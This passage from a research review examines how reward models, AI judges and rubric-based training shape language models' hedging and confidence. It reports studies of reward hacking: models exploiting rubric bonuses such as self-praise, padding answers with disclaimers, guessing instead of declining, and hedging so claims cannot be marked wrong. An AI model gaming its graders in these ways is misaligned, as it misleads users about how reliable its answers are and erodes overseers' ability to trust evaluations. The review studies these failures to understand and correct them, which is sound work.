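Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used to train models on the reward scores.

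PPO-M changes the reward model. For each pair of responses, the researchers made four versions by giving both the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r a high and a low confidence score. They then trained the reward model further by minimising this loss:

L = −E[ log σ(R(y_c, high) − R(y_c, low)) + log σ(R(y_r, low) − R(y_r, high)) ]

Here R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on the chosen response and to low confidence on the rejected one.

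PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence number from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares this score r̂ with a running average Δ of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is:

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

The researchers set w to 2, which makes the formula equivalent to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ). A model that states zero confidence receives the running average whatever the quality of its answer, while full confidence doubles the answer's distance from the average. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%, so the model earns more by stating low confidence when its answer is below average.

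Neither method requires labels for which answers are right. Both are therefore easy to apply to open-ended prompts, but they replace "right" with "chosen by a rater" or "scored above average by the reward model". If the reward model penalizes hedges in the text of an answer, PPO-C will pass that penalty on, since it strips out only the confidence number. PPO-C also doesn't reward honest probabilities. Its reward changes linearly with the stated confidence s, so when an answer's expected score is above average, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%, even if its actual confidence is only 70%.

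The researchers tested both methods on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with six sets of questions. Calibration error fell in nearly every comparison with ordinary PPO, and accuracy changed little. Discrimination improved much less reliably. These are three results for models that answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Model and questions | Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
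|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, common sense | PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| | PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |
| Llama3-8B, science | PPO | 0.068 | 0.65 | 91.1% |
| | PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.61 | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, science | PPO | 0.097 | 0.55 | 89.0% |
| | PPO-M | 0.011 | 0.51 | 88.8% |

In the first comparison, the model became much better calibrated but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the last, Mistral-7B ended up almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model with 88.8% accuracy that gave every answer a 9 out of 10 would have an ECE of 0.012, about what the researchers measured. They also found, on a different set of questions, that a model trained with PPO-M favoured 9 where one trained with ordinary PPO favoured 10. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lowering confidence on all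 answers alike, the numerical equivalent of blanket hedging.

The clearest sign of harm from a biased reward model comes from a control experiment in which the researchers added prompts asking for a confidence rating but kept the original reward model. On the science questions, Llama3-8B's AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.65 after ordinary PPO, and on the common-sense questions it was 0.51, compared with 0.58. Accuracy stayed about the same, but scoring the confidence ratings with a biased reward model left them almost useless for finding errors.

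Ordinary PPO harmed calibration less than Leng and colleagues suggest. When Llama3-8B answered directly, expected calibration error (ECE) fell after training on four of the six question sets. Accuracy also rose on those four sets, and higher confidence does not worsen calibration when accuracy rises to match it.

The same idea worked better with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Adding the PPO-M loss to DPO raised AUROC on all six sets of questions, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the science questions, it rose from 0.56 to 0.65 for direct answers. But accuracy sometimes fell. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy at counting objects dropped from 64.8% to 56.7%.

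Fein and colleagues later ran a similar test on their five reward models with labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred for the right answer and whether it had ranked that answer first. The highest correlation was 0.35, and the OpenAssistant model's was about zero. Deleting the internal directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Some reward models' preference for confidence therefore contains information about correctness, and fully correcting the bias removes that information too.

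### AI judges

EMBER, a benchmark from the 2024 study that tested people with an answer key, measures how AI judges treat hedges. One part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each marked right or wrong by a person and paired with a reference answer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to include a hedge or a strengthener, using the 20 most frequent phrases of each type in Zhou and colleagues' lists. Human annotators then checked the rewrites.

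The other part contains 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Either response could be plain, hedged or strengthened, which makes nine combinations. The judge had to pick the correct response and received every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour responses in a particular position.

The first two columns of figures show how often each judge accepted correct answers, all written by GPT-4. The last two show how often the judge picked the correct response from a pair.

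| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Both responses plain | Only the correct response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of right answers when they contained a hedge, even though its prompt included the reference answer. Its bias was smaller for answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where hedging lowered acceptance from 88.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4-turbo was the only judge that accepted slightly more of GPT-4's right answers when they were hedged, but it also penalised hedges when choosing between two responses.

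Most judges also rejected more wrong answers when the answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it was more inclined to call any hedged answer incorrect, including right ones, so the increase doesn't show that it judged more accurately.

Strengtheners usually distorted GPT-4o's judgments less than hedges did. It accepted 91.2% of GPT-4's right answers that contained a strengthener, close to the 92.7% for plain wording. When both responses in a pair contained hedges, its accuracy was 93.1%, almost the same as with two plain responses, so its errors came mostly from differences in wording between the two responses.

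Some of the hedges may have been stronger than the researchers intended. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A judge could reasonably read this as declining to answer. However, the people who marked hedged answers from the same benchmark did not have this problem, so the strength of the hedges probably explains only part of the effect.

In a final experiment, Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged, and 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Both responses could be right in this test, so style could influence the judge's choice more. A leaderboard based on such a judge could rank a better model below a worse one because the better model hedged.

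Larger judges were generally more robust, so current ones may be less biased. Fein and colleagues have retested newer reward models, but nobody appears to have done the same for the AI judges released in 2025 and 2026. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies a different bias in judges, still relies on the EMBER result when it reviews the penalty for uncertainty. GPT-4o's 19-point drop is therefore evidence about judges of its generation and may not apply to those in use now.

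The direction of the bias can also depend on what a judge is asked to look for. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance, to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

Penalizing a hedge on a right answer isn't necessarily a bias, because the hedge leads the reader to check the answer needlessly. Fein and colleagues allow for this in their ideal ranking, which puts a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer.

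Experiments with users suggest that hedging correct answers can make people less likely to accept them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), one version of an AI partner hedged according to an estimate of its own uncertainty. When it mistakenly hedged correct contributions, people's acceptance of them fell from 87% to 49%, although the researchers report no statistically significant differences for this version overall. In another version, the researchers hedged only wrong contributions. People's acceptance of those fell significantly, from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct contributions didn't change significantly.

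A grader who can't check an answer has to weigh these effects. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right, a hedge costs the reader c if it is right, and the warning is worth b if it is wrong. The hedge helps on average only if:

(1 − p) · b > p · c, or p < b / (b + c)

If warning readers about a wrong answer helps as much as making them check a right one hurts, a hedge is worthwhile only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the warning helps three times as much as the needless check hurts, a hedge is worthwhile when the answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. A grader who believes that 90% of answers are right would be justified in preferring plain wording in both cases. An average preference for plain answers, such as the one in the preference datasets, is therefore compatible with sensible grading.

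A hedge should raise a wrong answer's score because it warns the reader of an error, but nearly all the reward models lowered the score. Several also ranked an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not, which no reasonable estimate of a hedge's inconvenience to the reader would justify. Usefulness doesn't justify the AI judges' scores in EMBER either, because their task was to decide which answers were correct, and many of them had the reference answer.

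Marking down hedges can also be defended when the grader has no reference answer. If hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones, a hedge is evidence of an error, and a reward model that penalizes it will predict raters' choices more accurately. This defence holds only while the reward model scores text that already exists. A model trained on those scores can delete "I'm not sure" from a wrong answer and get a higher reward for the same mistake.

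## How training produces hedges that ignore what the model knows

Training makes hedges informative only if the score for a hedge depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model can either hedge it or state it plainly. If graders add the same amount b to the score of every hedged answer, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, a model that maximises its score will hedge every answer when b is positive and none when b is negative. A reader therefore cannot infer anything about p from whether the model hedges.

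Now suppose that a hedge loses *a* points when the answer is right and gains *c* points when it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging changes the expected score by *c*(1 − *p*) − *a*·*p*. Like a hedge's value to a reader, this change is positive only when *p* is below a threshold, here *c* / (*a* + *c*). With *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6, so the model scores highest by hedging answers with less than a 60% chance of being right and stating the rest plainly.

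In the earlier three-model example, Model B was right 90% of the time on 50 questions and 30% of the time on the other 50. The table shows how a hedge would affect the score on each half under three scoring methods.

| Effect of a hedge on the score | Expected change at p = 0.9 | Expected change at p = 0.3 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 always | +0.10 | +0.10 | Hedge every answer |
| −0.1 always | −0.10 | −0.10 | Never hedge |
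| −0.2 if right, +0.3 if wrong | −0.15 | +0.15 | Hedge only the weaker half |

When the score depends on correctness, hedging either all 100 answers or none of them earns zero points on average. Hedging only the weaker half earns 0.075 points per answer.

The model also needs an internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. If it is right half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, p is effectively 0.5 for every answer, and the same scheme rewards it for hedging all of them. A model that is right 70% of the time and also lacks this signal would never hedge.

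The grader also has to judge correctness accurately. If it misjudges both right and wrong answers with probability e, an answer with probability p of being right is graded as right with probability e + (1 − 2e)p, and the threshold for hedging moves from 0.6 to (0.6 − e) / (1 − 2e). At an error rate of 20%, the threshold is 0.67, which is still usable. At 40% it reaches 1, so the model gains by hedging every answer it isn't certain of. At 50% the grader's judgments are no better than chance, and the scheme amounts to a fixed bonus of 0.05 for every hedge.

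The bonus b may also vary by type of prompt. If graders like caution in medical answers and dislike it in trivia, b is positive for medicine and negative for trivia, and the model learns to hedge by subject. If the medical questions in a mixed set were harder, its hedges would look informative across the set.

### From a small bonus to a habit

These results describe the policy that would score highest, but training reaches a policy gradually and can reinforce only the answers that the model happens to write. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares their scores. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, give the usual formula:

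A_i = (S_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

S_i is the score of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely when A_i is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and one contains a hedge that earns a bonus b. The hedged answer gets an advantage A of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. These values are nearly the same whether b is 0.5 or 0.01, because b changes each answer's distance from the mean reward and the standard deviation σ in the same proportion. So when the answers are equally good, a judge's slight preference for hedging pushes the model toward hedging almost as hard as a strong preference would. The push is weaker if the answers differ in quality or the judge's scores are noisy, since both make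 σ larger.

If all eight answers contain a hedge, or none do, the bonus cancels out and training has no effect on hedging. This makes suppression hard to reverse. A developer could switch to a score that rewards well-placed hedges, but if the model no longer writes any, there are none to reinforce.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward very close to a fixed bonus, but for features other than hedges. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the answer earned an extra 0.5 points if a second judge found a chosen surface feature in it. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific output format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for medicine.

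In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The damage was sometimes large. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model scored 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

In the other two runs the model didn't exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that the model exploited features sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training. On the instruction-following prompts, the odds of the favoured words were about the same in successful and unsuccessful answers (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began around step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of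 0.53), and exploitation began around step 478. They attribute this to the ordinary score, which reinforces features that accompany good work and suppresses those that don't.

If this carries over to hedging, models should learn to drop hedges faster than they learn to add them. The error rates that *Wrong with Confidence* reports for hedged and unhedged answers give an odds ratio of about 0.38 for hedging and 2.6 for plain wording. This evidence is only suggestive, because six runs are few and the error rates compare answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. But hedges aren't hard for a model to produce once it has learned that they increase its reward. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the favoured words, it supplied them in all 300 trials, compared with 66% for the required format.

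### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Training can suppress expressions of uncertainty even when the grader doesn't score wording. If a program scores only the final answer, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher however small p is.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it declines those 40 questions and 64 on average if it guesses. Guessing also produces an average of 36 wrong answers, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone would still place a model that guesses above one that declines.

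If the model makes 16 independent guesses at one of the 40 questions during training, at least one is right about 81% of the time. GRPO then reinforces the right guess and makes a refusal in the same group less likely. If every guess is wrong, all the answers tie at zero and nothing changes. Since a refusal never scores higher than a guess, the model gradually stops refusing.

This explains confident guessing better than it explains confident wording. A hedge doesn't affect the score as long as the program can find the answer, so hedging a wrong answer gains nothing and c is 0 in the threshold c / (a + c). Any penalty for hedging a right answer, however small, then makes the threshold zero, and the model does best by never hedging. The penalty could come from a program that fails to recognise a hedged answer or, more often, from an AI judge. GPT-4o, for example, accepted far fewer right answers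 when they contained a hedge.

### Hedging to avoid errors

The opposite failure can occur when the score counts errors in a long answer. For each image that the model in training describes in *ClaimDiff-RL*, another model writes a reference caption. A judge that can see the image lists the differences between the two captions, checks each one against the image, and marks any errors as minor, medium or major. The main version of the reward is:

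R = ½ − ½ · (E_A − E_B) / (1.6 · D)

E_A and E_B are the errors in the model's caption and in the reference, weighted 1, 1.25 or 1.6 by severity. D is the number of differences. The researchers limit the fraction to between −1 and 1. A caption scores above 0.5 if it has fewer or milder errors than the reference.

The model can raise this reward by describing the image more accurately, or by making claims that are harder to mark as false. If an awning is orange, "the awning is red" is an error, but a judge may accept "the awning might be red or orange". To prevent this, the judge is instructed, "Do not reward ambiguity as a safe alternative when clear visual evidence is present." A hedge should therefore count as an error when it concerns something plainly visible, but may be acceptable when the image is unclear. But a judge won't apply such a rule perfectly. Three experts checked about 300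 labels that the same judge model gave in a related task and found that 87% were correct.

The researchers therefore added a discount based on a simple count of hedges:

R ← R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of hedges that a program finds in the caption, and n_free is one for every full 90 words. A 250-word caption can contain two hedges at no cost. With three it keeps 90.5% of its reward, and with seven it keeps 60.7%. The program searches for four kinds of phrase:

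- words of doubt such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be"
- approximations such as "about" and "roughly"
- alternatives such as "red or orange"
- admissions such as "hard to tell"

The model trained without the discount produced 1.75 hedges per 100 words, compared with 0.89 for the model trained with it. In a 250-word caption, that is 4.4 hedges compared with 2.2, so the discount brought the average down to roughly the free allowance. Both models were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the hedging came from training. The original model may already have hedged this often.

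It's also unclear whether the extra hedges were hiding errors. On 160 test images, the discount lowered the average number of false claims per caption from 1.60 to 1.52 but raised the average number of missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set, the trained model's captions went from averaging 0.52 more errors than the reference captions to 0.68 more. The discount halved the hedges, but these differences are too small and mixed to establish that it made the captions more accurate.

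Under this discount, how likely a claim must be to be wrong before hedging it helps the score depends on how many other differences the judge happened to list, which has nothing to do with how useful the hedge is to a reader. Suppose a caption would score 0.5 if a doubtful claim in it turned out to be right. If the judge has found ten differences, a major error in that claim would lower the score by 0.05, while a hedge beyond the allowance would lower it by 0.048. Even if the judge always accepted the hedge, it would raise the expected score only if the claim had at least a 95% chance of being wrong. With five differences, an error would lower the score by 0.1, so the break-even chance of error would fall to 48%.

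The incentives are better within the allowance, where a model with two free hedges gains most by using them on the two claims most likely to count as errors. The limit could make hedges more informative if the judge accepts them on doubtful claims, but the researchers don't test whether this happened. A model can also earn more free hedges by writing longer captions.

Penalising hedges may also encourage a model to leave out anything doubtful. In two comparison runs, the judge was told to penalise both false claims and strategic hedging, and gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. The captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. In the run without reference captions, the model's score for counting objects on a separate benchmark fell from 44.1 to 31.1. When a caption omits a doubtful detail, the reader also loses the sign that there is something to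 check, which a hedge such as "possibly three boats" would have provided.

### Can counting separate honest hedges from empty ones?

As with Models B and C, we can't tell from the number of hedges whether they are informative. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives the same discount to a caption with three hedges about a blurred sign and an equally long caption with three hedges about objects in plain view. The judge can tell them apart only by checking them against the image.

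A count based on wording also misses some hedges and includes words that aren't hedges. The published list includes "around" and "appears", so unless the code filters out ordinary uses, "a fence around the garden" and "the logo appears twice" would both count against the allowance. A model can also be vague without using any word on the list. The judge's instructions give "several Chinese characters" as an example of an evasive description when the text in the image is legible, and a search for listed words wouldn't catch it. The researchers acknowledge that models may learn to hedge in ways their program doesn't detect.

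The judge's own rule has a different weakness, which is that the model may be unable to interpret a clear image. Suppose a caption model can't reliably distinguish red from orange in a small part of a sharp photograph. "Red or orange" would honestly report its uncertainty, but the rule marks this as an error because the colour is clear to the judge. The model would score better by picking a colour or leaving it out. So the rule teaches the model to hedge when the image is ambiguous, whether or not the model is uncertain.

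This may be reasonable for captions, which are supposed to describe an image rather than the model's limits. For factual questions, the equivalent rule would penalise hedging whenever an expert knows the answer. That would discourage hedges on almost every question in a typical benchmark, including the ones the model gets wrong.

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* already checks individual claims against the image, so its verdicts could be used to test whether "possibly red" is wrong more often than "red". That would help separate hedges that reflect uncertainty from those that don't, but the discount uses only the count.

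### Rubrics that reward or forbid uncertainty

Rubrics can directly introduce a fixed bonus for hedging by making it a criterion. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a user asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ. A rubric written from the perspective of one general evaluator gives credit if the answer "Lists all NASDAQ-listed companies" and none for admitting that this is impractical. An answer that briefly describes Apple, Amazon and others passes.

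In their alternative, a language model writes criteria in five roles, including a user, an expert and a teacher, and these are then combined. The resulting rubric includes "Flags potentially outdated or incomplete data" and "Acknowledges if the request is too broad or infeasible". The second criterion suits the prompt because the request is infeasible. But a model can satisfy the first by adding the same sentence to almost any answer about companies, even if all its figures are current.

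Combining the roles also makes some acknowledgements worth more than intended. Besides the criterion about infeasible requests, the rubric has another about the impracticality of covering every company, each with a weight of 3. One sentence could satisfy most of both and earn up to 6 of the 25 available points. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates, partly because agreement between roles may indicate that a criterion matters. That reasoning is sensible for criteria that are hard to meet, but keeping overlapping criteria also raises the reward for boilerplate.

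The example answer that passes the combined rubric says a complete analysis is impractical and explains how a better answer would select and analyse companies, but it doesn't analyse any. It is more honest than an answer falsely presented as complete, though a user might still learn more from the paragraph about Apple and Amazon.

The combined rubric also includes the criterion "Avoids unverifiable or speculative claims", with a weight of 3. A hedged claim about a particular company, such as "Apple may be preparing to enter this market", could fail it. The rubric would then reward a general warning about the answer and penalize uncertainty about a specific claim, although the specific hedge is more useful to someone deciding what to check. The judge instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL* go further and mention hedging explicitly: "Penalize strategic hedging when the image evidence is clear."

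An automatic filter could remove rubric criteria that reward empty caution. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. The pipeline then adds missing criteria and deletes poor ones, including those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. "Expresses uncertainty" should be deleted under this rule, since "I'm not sure" satisfies it without answering the question. But the rule covers evasion in general, so its effect on hedging depends on how the language model applies it.

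The other ground for deletion is a low "strong–weak edge":

edge = (share of strong-model answers that pass) − (share of weak-model answers that pass)

The pipeline deletes a criterion if its edge, the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's, is below −0.10. It uses five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one, and checks each answer three times. Suppose a criterion requires a hedge, and four of the five strong answers and all three weak ones contain it. The edge is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the pipeline deletes the criterion, even if the question has no settled answer and hedging is correct. If the weaker model had guessed confidently in all three answers, the edge would be +0.8 and the criterion would survive this test. The filter tends to preserve the stronger model's hedging habits, which that model may have learned from biased scores.

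Rubricon seems to produce better rubrics overall. A small model trained on them scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest alternative set of automatically written rubrics. But HealthBench measures general answer quality, so a model could score higher without hedging in the right places.

### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

The best evidence that models exploit rubrics comes from work on medical and scientific answers that doesn't measure hedging specifically. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, each with its own rubric. They had three leading AI models compare its answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged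 without them.

The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judge used in training agreed with the panel of three on about 92% of criteria, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of this. Mahmoud and colleagues point instead to what the rubrics contained. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric requires, and it loses little if some of the additions are wrong.

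The criteria closest to hedging in these rubrics are those for safety disclaimers, such as "The response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action." They carried 8.4% of the weight. The share of these criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion. Yet the safety rating from judges without a rubric fell slightly.

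Advice to see a doctor is about as easy to add as a hedge, though it isn't strictly one because it doesn't weaken any particular claim. Its pattern during training also looks a lot like a learned habit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Longer answers met the disclaimer criteria more often (a correlation of 0.42), as did answers with more incorrect claims (0.19), but meeting the criteria had almost no relation to the share of claims that were incorrect (0.03).

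Judges can also make it easier for a model to drop a caveat by rewarding the claim alone, even when the rubric requires both. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases, from this run and three others, in which the training judge gave credit for a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. In 16.6% of them, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. The weaker of the two training judges wrongly gave credit in about seven times as many cases as the stronger one, although the types of mistake were similar.

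*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* found a similar reversal but attributed it to the way rubric rewards add up separate criteria. In a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, so a model can make up for a bad decision by adding hedges and disclaimers, which are among the easiest ways to gain points.

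Training on such a sum raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer is appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same training criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of it, raised the second score to 34.9. Having a judge read the whole list and give one overall rating raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1. Adding up criteria separately is therefore part of the problem, but grouping them recovered only about a third of the loss. Important errors that the rubrics omit may explain much of the rest.

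Both papers rely on AI judges, and results in the second varied widely with the choice of judge. When comparing medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. On scientific answers, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. The 78.4% reported by Mahmoud and colleagues may also depend on the choice of judges, although their three judges agreed on the direction of the change.

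*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests what a rubric rewards before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changes. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. The paper doesn't test adding a hedge, but the same method would measure a, b and c directly. A developer could insert "I may be wrong" into answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong, then compare how the reward changes for each group. If the changes were the same, the rubric would be rewarding the phrase regardless of whether the answer was right.

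## Whether the hedges of trained models track their accuracy

Trained models hedge their wrong answers more often than their right ones, but the difference is usually too small to help a reader much. *Wrong with Confidence* measured this difference without asking models to hedge. It tested five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) on 142 factual questions, covering topics including trivia, geography, clinical knowledge and common misconceptions. The prompt asked only for an accurate and concise answer, and the request for concision may have discouraged hedging.

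Two raters sorted the wording of each answer into three levels. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". The middle level included both plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely", so some weak hedges count as unhedged. The raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. This shows that they applied the same rule, though a reader might draw the line elsewhere.

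The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. When wording has only two levels, AUROC, the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, depends only on the gap between these rates:

AUROC = ½ + ½ · (0.247 − 0.111) ≈ 0.57

With all three levels, the researchers got 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedges also improve the Brier score only slightly. A reader who ignored the wording and always assumed the models' average accuracy would score about 0.247. Knowing exactly how often hedged and unhedged answers were right would improve that to about 0.239.

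Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Wrong answers were still more likely to be hedged than correct ones, and this doesn't seem to be only because models hedge on hard questions. When the researchers gave each question and each model its own baseline rate of hedging, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

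Each question also came in an incomplete form with the same answer. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and guessed on the rest. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

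The AUROC of 0.56 excludes requests for clarification, which were arguably the most useful expressions of uncertainty in the study. The models rarely declined to answer complete questions, so they did respond to missing information. But when they guessed anyway, their wording hardly reflected that information was missing.

The same models added cautious wording freely elsewhere. When they answered 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, 90.8% of answers included a safety caveat. With the prefix "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", the figure rose to 99.2%, even though some questions were about ladders or grease fires rather than medicine. The result shows how strongly a cue in the prompt can affect caution, although a safety caveat isn't a hedge.

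### Hedges on request

Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained a hedge or a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty), compared with about 65% when the prompt asked for one. Across all their prompts, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, while guessing would give 25%. The wording was therefore informative, but a reader who trusted the strengtheners would have been wrong almost half the time.

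Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each model answered the same 7,494 questions in every language, after ten examples, five with certain wording and five with uncertain wording. Native speakers rated GPT-4o's wording as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings labelled the Llama answers.

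GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording. The Llama models were about equally accurate at all three strengths of wording, so their wording was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was right. GPT-4o got 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong, compared with 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

GPT-4o's rate of hedging also depended heavily on the language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Its accuracy on the benchmark was nearly the same in the two languages, at 77% and 76%. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers tend to hedge more and Mandarin speakers less, so the model appears to have learned each language's habits. Different people rated each language, and their agreement was only fair to moderate, so the exact shares of weak and strong expressions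 are uncertain. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the overall rate of hedging is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

Readers can learn what a model's own hedges mean only if each hedge consistently goes with about the same chance that the answer is right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for seven models on seven question sets covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics, medicine and law.

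They prompted each model to express its confidence in words and recorded how often answers with each phrase were right. If answers containing "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time on the training questions, they assigned the phrase a value of 80%. They then used these values to predict accuracy on new questions from the same set and from the other sets. For comparison, they also asked the models for numerical confidence. The first three columns of figures below are calibration errors in percentage points. The last column is the correlation between the phrases' rankings on different question sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

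| Model | Phrases, same set | Phrases, other sets | Stated numbers | Consistency of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 0.21 |

Within one set, the phrases predicted accuracy better than the stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But this comparison favours the phrases, because the researchers fitted the phrases' values to the model's results but took the numbers at face value. Fitting the numbers in the same way might have closed the gap.

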